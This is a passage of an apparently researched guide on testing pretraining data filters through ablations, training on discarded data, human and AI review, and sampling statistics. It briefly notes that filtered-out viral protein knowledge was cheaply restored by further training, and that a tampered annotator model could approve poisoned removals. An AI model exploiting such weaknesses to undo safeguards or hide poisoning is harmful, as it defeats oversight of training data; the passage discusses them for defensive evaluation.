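The larger the pool, the more training it takes for unfiltered data to overtake rule-based filtering. With a model of 1 billion parameters, this took about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. With a model of 80 million parameters, unfiltered data overtook filtering on the smallest pool but never on the largest.

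Mohri's team extended this pattern to the full pool to get its estimate of about 10³⁰ operations. The team calculated it in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other four passes through the data, and got similar answers. The second estimate implies a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters.

The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one they tested, so the estimate is a long extrapolation. Some of the crossing points behind it are themselves projections from unfinished trends, and some involve dozens of passes through the same data. The estimate compares unfiltered data only with rule-based filtering, so it gives no crossing point for a quality classifier. A small random sample also contains far fewer duplicates than the whole web. In the 670-million-token experiment, the DCLM version had only about 14 million tokens left, which might have put it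 at an unfair disadvantage. The team repeated that test with 100 million DCLM tokens, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

The formula for the best threshold would reach 100% much sooner, at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than the largest training runs already use. The two estimates don't really conflict, because that study started with data that was already partly filtered, so keeping 100% of it still left out much of the raw web. The study also warns that the formula may fail at such extremes.

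### Which conclusions carry over

Small training runs are most reliable when they show a large gap between two very different datasets. If the gap is several times the variation between seeds and appears at more than one learning rate, it will probably persist in moderately larger models. A narrow win for one threshold over another, or for slightly stricter deduplication, is much less reliable. Most of the reversals above involve choices of that kind.

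On the whole, the evidence on filter strictness suggests that a large model can use documents that would hold back a small one. A developer choosing a threshold from small runs should therefore lean towards keeping more data, and should test the candidate thresholds at two or three model sizes to see whether the best one changes.

Whether to filter at all depends on how much compute the training run uses relative to the size of the data pool. Filtering still helps a general English model trained on the whole web. But one pass of a 1-billion-parameter model through 670 million tokens takes only about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, far less than a standard FineWeb run. Someone building a model from a small archive, or for a language with little text online, might already be past the point where filtering helps. The usual comparison wouldn't show this, because it trains both models on the same number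 of unrepeated tokens. To check, the developer would need to train on the filtered and unfiltered versions for as many passes as the real run will use.

The choice of benchmarks needs checking too. In models with 7 billion parameters, the filter that ranks documents by similarity to benchmark questions beat DCLM's classifier by 1.7 points on the ten benchmarks it targeted, but scored 2.1 points lower on 39 others.

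Varying everything at once would take too much compute, so it makes sense to start with the checks that need the least. Repeating the runs for the two leading filters with new seeds shows whether the difference between them is more than noise. Repeating them at a much lower learning rate shows whether the difference depends on the training settings. The developer can then test the best three or four filters at a larger scale, not just the winner. In tests by Wang's team, the top choice from standard small runs could be far worse than the best dataset available, and the gap shrank as more candidates were tested at large scale.

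## What does training on the discarded data reveal?

Comparing filtered with unfiltered data shows whether a filter helps on average, but not what it threw away. Developers can learn more about the discarded data by training a model on it. If the filter works as intended, that model should do worse than one trained on the documents the filter kept.

### Three models from one pool

The full design extends an ablation run to three models, one trained on the documents the filter kept, one on those it discarded, and one on a random sample of the whole pool. The developer then compares them on each task and topic as well as on average.

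The gap between the kept and random models measures the effect of using the filter, as in an ordinary ablation run. The gap between the kept and discarded models shows whether the filter separated better documents from worse ones, and it is easier to detect when a filter removes only a little. Suppose the filter keeps a share *k* of the tokens. If a model's score were simply the average of what its documents contribute, then:

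kept − random = (1 − *k*) × (kept − discarded)

where each word stands for that model's score. Suppose the discarded model scores 4 points below the kept one. For a filter that removes 5% of the pool, the ordinary comparison would show a gap of only 0.2 points, which would be lost in the noise. For a filter that removes 90%, it would show 3.6 points, and the random model would be nearly the same as the discarded one.

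Real scores don't average this neatly, so the random model is still worth training. If it beats both others on some topic, the kept and discarded documents probably complement each other, and filtering removes some of that variety.

Random removal is also the baseline for a check in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that takes less compute because it requires no training. A classifier removes more and more documents, and the check tracks the average quality of those that remain, as rated by a judge. Random removal leaves this average unchanged, and removal in the judge's own order gives the highest possible average. A useful classifier falls between the two.

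### Matching tokens and repeats

Models usually improve with more text, so if a filter keeps 10 billion tokens and discards 90 billion, a model trained on all the discards has an unfair advantage over one trained on the kept text. Repeating the kept documents nine times would make the totals equal, but a model learns less from the ninth pass than from the first. The simplest fair test is to train one model on the kept tokens and another on 10 billion of the discarded tokens, with one pass each.

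Developers who plan to repeat documents in the real training run can instead match the number of repeats across the datasets they compare. Reflection did this when it compared classifiers, using the same token budget and the same average number of repeats for each.

Researchers can also test whether repetition matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) repeated a 219-million-token collection of safety text to fill a 500-million-token stage of training, then measured the effect on refusal of harmful requests after later training. A single pass produced most of the effect, so repetition can't have been the main cause.

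Small runs can also hide duplicates. Hugging Face simulated a 20-trillion-token dataset in which every document appears 100 times. In a sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once, while in a sample of 1 trillion, most appeared several times. A small test could therefore make heavily duplicated discards look better than they would in full training.

### How discarded data changed FineWeb

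The best-known test of discarded data followed a disappointing attempt by Penedo and colleagues to remove duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots together. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, deleting any page that matched one in a snapshot they had already processed. This cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, and the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text. Yet a model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens did hardly any better than one trained on data with no deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, an older public dataset.

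The team then looked at one old snapshot, 2013-48, in which deduplication had kept about 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. These counts work out to about 6% kept and 94% removed, though the paper gives 10% and 90%. The removed text still contained many copies of the same pages, so the team deduplicated it separately, leaving 171 billion tokens. They trained models on 28 billion tokens from each set, the kept text and the deduplicated removed text.

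Training on the removed text produced a better model than training on the kept text. The team read samples of both and found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the kept text.

The likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online. Later snapshots include them again, so the procedure deleted the 2013 copies. A spam page that soon disappeared had no later match, so the procedure kept it. Deduplication left one copy of each good page, in a newer snapshot, but didn't remove the junk, which therefore made up a larger share of the dataset.

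Penedo's team switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. They also tried several lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, but all made the results worse. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm.

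The team then used the failed version to design new filters. They compared more than 50 statistics between the two versions of the 2013-48 snapshot, treating the separately deduplicated one as good text and the other as bad. Pages with few lines ending in punctuation were much more common in the bad version, so the team added the 12% punctuation rule to FineWeb's final pipeline.

A plain ablation run had already revealed a problem. Training on the removed text showed where it was, and reading samples showed what kind of page had caused it.

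### Turning a filter upside down

Another way to test a filter is to reverse it, so that it removes the documents it rates best. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this on C4 with both Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic a text is, and the quality classifier behind Google's PaLM model. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on questions from several fields. The changes below are relative to a model trained on the whole dataset.

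| Filter | Share kept | All questions | Books | Academic | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% | −2.2% | +6.4% | +1.2% |
| Remove lowest quality | 73% | +1.2% | −3.5% | +1.0% | −0.3% |
| Remove highest quality | 73% | −3.1% | +2.1% | −2.7% | −5.0% |
| Remove most toxic | 76% | −2.0% | −0.9% | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Remove least toxic | 92% | +1.7% | +3.8% | +4.9% | +0.4% |

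The fairest comparison is between the normal and reversed quality filters that each keep 73%, because both leave the same amount of text. The normal filter led to scores 4.3 points higher on average, so the classifier does pick out useful documents. But on questions about books, the reversed filter led to scores 5.6 points higher. Every normal quality filter the team tried lowered scores on book questions, the strictest by 6.7%. This consistency suggests that normal filtering removes something useful for those questions, even though the classifier rates books themselves highly.

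The toxicity results are harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues note that removing toxic text may have lowered scores by leaving less data. The quality filters also left less data but raised scores, so a smaller dataset isn't always worse. Still, measuring how much of the 2.0% loss came from the smaller size would require training a model on a random 76% of C4. The team also couldn't repeat its runs because of the cost of training, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

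### When bad data helps later training

A model trained on discarded data may look worse at first but turn out better after further training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, to the training data of 1-billion-parameter models. They kept the amount of clean C4 text constant, raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in increments of five percentage points, and trained two models at each level.

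Training on more 4chan text generally made the models more toxic when no further measures were applied. On one test scored from 0 to 100, average toxicity was 41.4 for models trained only on clean text and 49.5 for those trained on a mix with 10% toxic text. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Weak steering lowered the score to 36.3 for the clean models and 16.3 for the mixed models. Training on pairs of better and worse answers also worked better on the mixed models, which scored 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean models.

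The researchers think training on more toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the mixed model's internal activity. With steering, the benefit peaked when about 10% of the training text was toxic.

The amount of clean text stayed constant, so the models with added 4chan posts trained on more text, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. The extra text might explain why a moderate amount of toxic data also raised MMLU scores, but it probably doesn't explain the large difference in toxicity after steering. A fair control would add the same amount of C4 text instead of 4chan posts.

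A developer who tested the models only after pretraining would have concluded that removing toxic text makes a model less toxic. If a filter is meant to change how the finished assistant behaves, the comparison should include the models after their later training.

### Removing viruses from protein models

Researchers can more easily see what a model loses to filtering when they know exactly what the filter removed and have a test for it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) had both in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as text models learn from words. The team intended the loss in this case, since they removed viral proteins from the training data as a safeguard meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of openly released models.

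The team trained models of five sizes on filtered and unfiltered data, using the same number of steps and about 315 billion tokens for each. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences. The team then tested how well each model's ranking of mutations by predicted effect matched the ranking measured in laboratory experiments.

In models with 3 billion parameters, this filter lowered the average rank correlation on 18 viral tests by 0.116, from about 0.26 to 0.14. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models differed by no more than 0.01.

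With a narrower filter that removed only the viral proteins themselves, the loss depended on model size. The table compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, using 31 viral mutation tests and the models' loss when predicting hidden parts of viral sequences.

| Parameters | Change in rank correlation | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.001 | +0.006 |
| 35 million | −0.002 | +0.019 |
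| 150 million | −0.019 | +0.074 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | +0.125 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | +0.173 |

The three smallest models showed no statistically significant change on the mutation tests, because they predicted the effects of viral mutations poorly even with viral training data. But the loss rose significantly at every model size. A developer limited to small models should therefore measure how well they predict the kind of text the filter removes, as well as whether they can answer questions about it.

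Maiwald and colleagues also continued training the filtered models on the viral sequences that the filter had removed, using about 1.3 billion tokens. This restored average performance at every model size, and the computing cost less than $80 in every case. On the 18 viral tests, the restored 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one.

If returning the discarded data closes the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, that is good evidence that the filter caused it, but the test needs a control. When the team trained the filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, the model recovered 63% of its original shortfall on viral tests without seeing any more viral data. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between them shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091. Both models should therefore get the same extra training before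 anyone credits the returned data with the improvement.

The team trained only one model for each size and dataset, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the differences grow steadily with model size, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What these tests can miss

Text models have the same problem with size. The results of Mohri and colleagues suggest that discarded data may be useful for training a much larger model even if a small model trained on it performs poorly.

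Mistakes on rare subjects are even harder to detect. Suppose that Olmo 3's pipeline had wrongly removed a million bicycle repair guides of average length before quality scoring. A 28-billion-token sample of its discards would contain about 115,000 tokens from these guides, or perhaps a hundred pages, which is too little for a model to learn much about bicycles.

Averages can also hide a loss. Only 31 of the 217 mutation tests in the protein study involved viruses, so an average drop of 0.124 on those would lower the overall average by less than 0.02. The viral average also combines very different results, with a drop of 0.342 for the viral family that includes HIV but only 0.018 for the one that includes influenza.

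A good result doesn't prove that the data should have been kept either. The pages removed from the 2013 snapshot made good training data, but the full dataset still had copies of them. Before restoring discarded data, a developer should check whether the kept data already contains the same material.

### Splitting up the discards

Developers can learn more from the discarded data by dividing it into groups and training on each group separately. The easiest way is to group documents by the step that removed them, such as the language filter, a heuristic rule, deduplication or the quality classifier. If all the discards are mixed together, spam removed by a rule could hide the value of good pages removed by the classifier. Separate training also shows which step needs fixing.

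Sorting documents by content can uncover useful training data that a single quality score misses. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Amazon researchers divided web documents into 200 groups by quality score and tested material from below the top group. They labelled it for properties such as depth of reasoning and how long the information would stay useful. Training on documents from groups 191–199 chosen with the best combination of labels gave better results than training on the whole top group, by 6.7% on reasoning and 13.7% on coding. Selected documents from lower groups, which developers often discard, also gave better coding results than the top group.

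Keeping only text that stays useful over time improved the top group as well, so part of the gain came from a property that the quality scores didn't capture at any level. The gain therefore doesn't mean that the scores ranked the text backwards. Keeping only text that isn't tied to a particular culture or place, however, slightly worsened results on MMLU, which includes law and regional history.

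Some developers rewrite discarded documents instead of selecting from them. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes using a language model to improve documents that passed basic rules but that quality filters would normally reject. Models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters did better when trained on high-quality web text plus the best rewritten text than on the web text alone. But the rewriting model may have added knowledge of its own, so the gain doesn't show how much value the original documents had.

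To train a separate model for each of 24 topics, with two versions of the data and two seeds, a developer would need 96 runs, or about 30,000 H100 hours if each used as much compute as a standard FineWeb run. Training one model on each version and dividing the test text instead takes less compute. Penedo's team did this with Paloma, a collection of text grouped by source. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while the model trained on the broader FineWeb was better on Reddit posts and on tweets in African American English, which shows where the educational filter had weakened coverage.

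Testing many topics also produces false alarms. If each of 24 topics has a 5% chance of showing a difference through noise alone, the developer should expect about one such result even from a harmless filter. Repeating the runs with new seeds and checking only the topics that stood out the first time would remove most of these false alarms.

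## What can people learn by reading kept and rejected documents?

Training on discarded data can show that a filter removed something useful, but someone has to read the pages to find out what it was. Reading is also the most direct way to find pages the filter removed by mistake. However, reviewers often disagree, and a page that people like may do little to improve a model.

### What reviewers decide

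The simplest question for a reviewer is whether to keep or remove a document. When Li's team studied human judgement for DCLM, reviewers marked each document as good or bad for training a language model. Their instructions were to look at the benchmarks the model would be tested on, consider whether the page would help with everyday requests such as cooking a dish, and watch for harmful content. One example of a bad document was a list of dial-in codes for a church prayer line.

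A yes-or-no answer doesn't explain the decision, so in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) also asked what harm could follow both from keeping the text and from removing it. For the bicycle hub guide, a reviewer might write that keeping it lets in a few advertisements, while removing it loses practical instructions.

Other teams use a graded scale. Ali, Brack and colleagues (*Judging Quality Across Languages*, 2025) had people score pages from 0 to 5, using FineWeb-Edu's prompt as guidelines. Some reviewers in a pilot misunderstood the task despite the written guidelines, so the team held a training session before the main study.

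### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who rarely remove anything will agree most of the time even if they decide at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two reviewers who worked for Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. These invented counts for 100 sentences give the same result:

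| | B removes | B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removes | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| A keeps | 7 | 76 | 83 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 9 + 76 = 85 sentences. If one removed 17% of sentences at random and the other removed 16%, both would remove 0.17 × 0.16 = 2.7% of sentences and both would keep 0.83 × 0.84 = 69.7%, so chance agreement is 72.4%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.724) ÷ (1 − 0.724), or 0.46.

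Most of the reviewers' agreement in this example is on sentences that both would keep. Of the 24 sentences that at least one reviewer would remove, both would remove only nine. If each reviewer had removed half the sentences, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Raw agreement figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. In the DCLM study, pairs of reviewers agreed 71% of the time. If all the reviewers rated about the same share of documents as good, kappa was at most 0.42. Ali and colleagues found that at least two of three reviewers gave the same score to 78.5% of documents. Reviewers picking from six scores at random would do so 44% of the time.

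### The reasons behind the answers

Stranisci and colleagues took sentences that mention gender or regional origin from a Common Crawl snapshot. They ran these sentences through four filters (two word lists and two classifiers) and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's prompts and replies. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences, chosen to include extra cases where the filters and guardrails disagreed. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged.

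These percentages aren't error rates for normal use, because the sample contains so many disputed cases. Two students also can't represent the range of views on what is harmful. Their reasons are more useful to a developer, and the researchers sorted them into categories:

| Subject | Reason to remove | Count | Reason to keep | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Soft invitation to risky behaviour | 35 | Practical information | 76 |
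| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Political viewpoint | 54 |
| Race | Racialised objectification | 32 | Representation of a group | 37 |
| Sex work | Sexualised commodification | 41 | Visibility of sex workers | 22 |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

One classifier flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart. A reviewer wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose health information. If reviewers often give medical reasons for keeping flagged text, a developer knows to fix how the filter handles medical text.

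Some disagreements are about values. Reviewers recommended removing an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified them, but keeping an escort agency's advertisement so that sex workers wouldn't go unrepresented. Clearer instructions would help only if the developer first decided which harm matters more.

Counts over a larger set can show which documents to read next. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central America. The 99.3% rate might come from a batch of near-identical spam pages rather than a general bias, and reading a few dozen of the sentences would probably show which.

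### Choosing which documents to read

Some teams read very few documents. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, used 100 texts to choose an annotator, which then labelled more than a million documents. They scored 50 of these texts, all Romanian web pages, by hand. The other 50 were web pages translated from English that kept their FineWeb-Edu classifier scores, so half the test measured agreement with an existing filter.

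Turki and colleagues read the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring documents for each classifier. They also read the 20 documents that rose furthest in the ranking, and the 20 that fell furthest, when they replaced a single-language classifier with another one.

Reading documents turned up a French text with plausible grammar and no meaning. The French-only classifier scored it 0.996 out of 1, while the multilingual one scored it 0.02. To check whether this was a fluke, the team generated 10,000 nonsense texts and compared the classifiers' scores in three languages. The multilingual classifier's advantage held in French, was much weaker in Spanish and disappeared in Chinese. A developer who read only the first example might have expected the advantage in every language.

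A large change in rank doesn't always change whether a document is kept. One French essay on poetry ranked almost 19 million places higher with the multilingual classifier than with the French-only one. But the French-only classifier had already scored it 0.13, above the cutoff of about 0.045 for the top 10%, so a developer keeping that share would have kept the essay with either classifier.

Reading only the highest- and lowest-scoring documents also misses those near the threshold, where a small scoring error can change whether a page is kept. Reviewers would learn more from a set that includes pages just above and just below the threshold, along with random samples of all kept and all discarded pages.

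### Right order, wrong scores

Human labels can also test annotators. Ali and colleagues started with 511 English pages, roughly 100 for each score from 0 to 4 and only 11 with a score of 5. Three people scored each page, from a pool of fifteen mostly with technical backgrounds. The team then used DeepL and GPT-4o to translate the pages into 35 languages and asked several language models to score every version.

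Google's Gemma-3-27B came closest to ranking the pages as people did, but it was among the worst at matching their exact scores, because it tended to score pages one point too high. Suppose people score five pages 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is the same, but a cut-off of 3 would keep three pages instead of two.

The team therefore set its thresholds by percentile. In a test on Spanish data, it built one training set from the top 30% of pages according to a classifier based on Gemma's labels, and another from the top 30% according to a classifier based on Llama's. Models trained on the two sets performed about equally well. Keeping only pages that ranked highly with three classifiers, each based on a different annotator, worked better than using the Gemma-based or Llama-based classifier alone.

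A developer who replaces one annotator with another should compare their scores as well as how they rank documents. If the developer keeps the old fixed threshold, a one-point shift in scores could greatly change how much text the filter discards.

The translated test checks only whether a model scores a translated page as people scored the English original, so it can't show how well the model judges pages that Irish or Armenian speakers wrote for each other. Those pages may cover subjects missing from the English sample.

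### When human judgement doesn't predict a useful filter

Li's team tested whether filters that agree with people also produce better models. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors volunteered to label 499 random documents that had already passed heuristic rules and deduplication. Three people labelled each document, and the team used the majority label.

The team compared each filter with these labels using ROC-AUC, the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing would score 50%. The team then trained models on roughly the top 15% of documents from each filter, using the same training settings.

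A language model's answers about whether each document was useful matched human judgement best, with a ROC-AUC of about 82%. But the best fastText filters led to better models, as in DCLM's main comparison. Several led to CORE scores above 31, compared with about 28.5 for the language model's selection. Yet the best and worst fastText filters both had a ROC-AUC of about 73%.

Individual benchmarks showed no consistent pattern either. Filters that agreed more with human reviewers did slightly better on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, and worse on SQuAD, a reading test. Agreement explained less than 30% of the variation in scores on either test. The team used only the 281 documents on which all three reviewers agreed for these comparisons, so careless labelling can't fully explain the lack of a pattern.

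Li's team suspects that people choose collections with too little variety. A reviewer judges one page at a time and may approve the hundredth bicycle repair guide as readily as the first, although the hundredth adds much less to the collection. The result also comes only from small training runs.

How much agreement with human reviewers matters depends on the filter's purpose. If a developer wants higher benchmark scores, low agreement isn't a good reason to reject a filter that achieves them. If the filter is meant to remove hate speech or text in the wrong language, human judgement defines the right answer, and a benchmark gain can't make up for misclassifying documents.

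The DCLM result suggests that developers shouldn't choose between general quality filters by reading documents. They should still read what the filter they choose discards, because the CORE score doesn't identify which documents were wrongly removed.

### An AI agent as auditor

AI agents (language models that use tools over many steps) can now do some of the reading. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 read-only access to the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. The agent could count and group documents freely but could read no more than 300 in each of three runs. Its instructions didn't mention any particular fault to look for.

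For each problem it reported, the agent had to write a rule that selects the affected documents, count them, and list what the rule might wrongly select. The runs cost less than $3 each and produced seven distinct findings. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing which finding, if any, each document came from.

The labels supported six of the seven findings. In the samples for those six, 53–100% of documents were defective, compared with 8% in a random sample. The labels did not support the seventh, a supposed network of machine-translated pages, where the speaker found only one defective document among the 14 labelled.

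The largest finding was a content farm of 1.4 million machine-generated pages on free hosting services, which made up 5.3% of the documents. The pages had high language scores and no near duplicates, so most would have passed stricter versions of the existing checks.

The seven rules use information already stored with each document, and together they take 0.7 seconds to run on the whole dataset. Developers can therefore reuse them as tests on later releases. Used as filters, they would remove 6.1% of documents and 16.3% of words. Leaving out the unsupported finding would lower these figures to about 5.8% of documents and 13% of words.

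Even a well-supported rule can remove acceptable pages. The native speaker judged that 5 of 19 pages from the content farm were not defective. If that share holds for the whole farm, removing the farm would discard about 370,000 acceptable pages. Because the sample is so small, the number could plausibly be from 170,000 to 690,000.

A simpler method found at least as much as the agent did. Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model, without tools, short extracts from the 300 documents with the lowest language scores. This produced four confirmed rules for $1.03, while each agent run produced two or three. The agent was mainly useful for measuring each problem across the whole dataset and explaining why the existing filters had missed it. The audit covered only documents that the pipeline had kept, and nobody knows what share of the remaining faults the rules catch.

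### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the filter

A model can review far more documents than people can, but it may make the same mistakes as the filter. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 100 documents and a reviewing model normally catches 80% of such errors, missing 20. If half the wrongful removals came from a misjudgement that the reviewing model shares, it would miss all 50 of those and 10 of the other 50, for a total of 60.

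Using another company's model may not solve this. Ali and colleagues trained classifiers on labels from Google, Meta and Mistral models. Rank correlations between the classifiers' scores were above 0.87, but in a separate test the best classifier's correlation with human labels averaged only 0.74. These figures don't precisely measure shared error, because they come from different documents and the classifiers shared an embedding model. Still, agreement among three such models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers.

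Two of the guardrails studied by Stranisci and colleagues had a kappa of about 0.5 with the list of sexual words, which ignores context. A developer who used these guardrails to check the list would probably have approved many removals that human readers would reverse.

A model's suggestions can also influence the people checking it. In the Slovak audit, a model proposed whether to accept each finding, and the native speaker adopted its verdicts without considering each one separately. But the speaker had labelled the documents beforehand, without seeing any suggestions, so the evidence behind those verdicts was independent of the model's suggestions.

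The best use of a model is therefore to search for suspicious groups of documents, which people then sample and label. People should also read a random sample of the documents the model didn't flag, because these could contain errors that the model and filter share. The sample has to be large enough to include such errors.

Human review matters more if someone may have tampered with the annotator. If the same model reviews the discarded data, it could approve the removals that the tampering caused. A person could recognise that those pages were wrongly removed if they appeared in the sample, but couldn't see a signal hidden in ordinary-looking text.

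## How many discarded documents must be sampled to find systematic removal?

A reviewer can notice a wrongly removed page only if the sample of discarded documents contains one. For a rare subject, finding one can require more reading than any team could manage, and a single page wouldn't show that the filter treats the subject unusually. Counting how many pages on the subject survived the filter requires far fewer documents, but the developer has to know which subject to check.

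### The chance of seeing one affected document

Suppose a share *p* of the discards belongs to the group the developer is looking for, such as wrongly removed bicycle repair guides. A randomly chosen discard falls outside the group with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them all fall outside it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that probability can be no more than 0.05:

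*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| Share of discards | Documents to sample | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5,000 hours |

If a million of the 243 billion documents discarded for Olmo 3 were removed wrongly, a reviewer would have to sample about 730,000 discards at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At one minute per document, reading that sample would take about six years of full-time work.

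These figures assume that the reader recognises every affected document in the sample. A reader who recognises only half of them needs a sample twice as large. Someone who wants at least five examples, to see what they have in common, needs about 9 ÷ *p* documents instead of 3 ÷ *p*.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a random sample of *n* discards contains no false removals, the developer can be 95% confident that false removals make up less than 3 ÷ *n* of all discards. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes using it to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

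The rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age, but the limit is much higher for them. If a sample of 3,000 discards includes no false removals, the limit is 0.1% for discards in general. If only 60 of the 3,000 are medical pages, the limit for medical pages is 5%.

*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) shows that finding no errors in a very small sample proves little. Decontamination is the common practice of deleting training items that copy benchmark questions. Xin tested eight decontamination rules on 16 sets of maths problems. Two reviewers labelled the possible matches for 80 training items without knowing which rules had flagged them. Xin counted an item as a false removal only if all its possible matches were wrong, because an item that only resembles one benchmark question may be a copy of another.

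The loosest rule would have removed 59 of the 80 items, and 52 of those removals were false. This result is enough to reject the rule, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of its removals that are false runs from about 77% to 95%. Another rule, which used a language model to judge doubtful matches, would have removed only six items. None of the six was a confirmed false removal, but one case was unresolved.

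The rule of three is unreliable for samples smaller than about 30. For six cases, the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, and it rises to 58% if the unresolved case was a false removal. Even the lower figure would allow for more than 500 false removals among the 1,314 items that this rule removes from the full datasets. (Both limits are rough, because Xin drew five items from each dataset instead of sampling the removals directly.)

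### Elusion tests

Lawyers have a similar problem in US lawsuits, where each side must search its own files for relevant documents and may reject hundreds of thousands of others. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the rejected documents and count the relevant ones. The share that is relevant estimates the elusion rate, which for a data filter would be the share of discards that are false removals.

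In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, a July 2023 ruling in a US patent case, Favro examined one such test, in which the company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 rejected documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That rate suggests about 490 relevant documents among all those rejected, but with only two in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,800.

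The other side then proposed a new keyword search. All 28 documents it found were relevant, and none were in the sample. Favro wrote that the low elusion rate might therefore be misleading, and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

The sample covered only 0.4% of the rejected documents, so even if it was drawn correctly, it had about an 89% chance of missing all 28. A 95% chance of including at least one would have required a sample of about 60,000 documents. The keyword search found these documents easily because someone knew which names to look for.

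Grossman and Cormack (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. If 1% of a collection is relevant and a search finds none of it, the elusion rate is still only 1%. They recommend also estimating how many relevant documents the search found, using reviewers who don't know which documents it rejected.

Suppose a filter keeps 100 million pages and discards 900 million. Reviewers judge that 70% of a sample of kept pages meet the filter's purpose, as do 32 of 1,600 sampled discards, an elusion rate of 2%. The filter has then kept about 70 million suitable pages and discarded about 18 million, so even with an elusion rate of only 2%, it has lost about a fifth of the suitable pages.

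### Counting survivors on one subject

The developer needs to know whether the filter removes pages on a particular subject, such as bicycle repair, more often than other pages. Finding a good repair guide among the discards doesn't show that anyone intended to remove such guides, because a filter that removes 90% of all pages will probably remove most of them too.

Suppose a pool of 10 million pages contains 200 on one subject. An ordinary filter removes 90% of all pages. A second filter does the same, except that it removes 99% of the pages on this subject.

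| Pages on the subject | Ordinary filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discards | 180 | 198 |
| Expected survivors | 20 | 2 |

The discards look much the same either way, but the number of survivors differs tenfold. If each page had an independent 10% chance of surviving, the chance of two or fewer survivors would be about 1 in 5 million. The 95% confidence interval for this subject's removal rate would be 96.4% to 99.9%, well above the ordinary rate of 90%.

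Someone sampling at random would have to read about 136,000 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 198 discards. The comparison needs only a way to find the 200 pages, such as a keyword search, and a record of what the filter did with each, so the developer must keep the discards or at least enough information to identify them.

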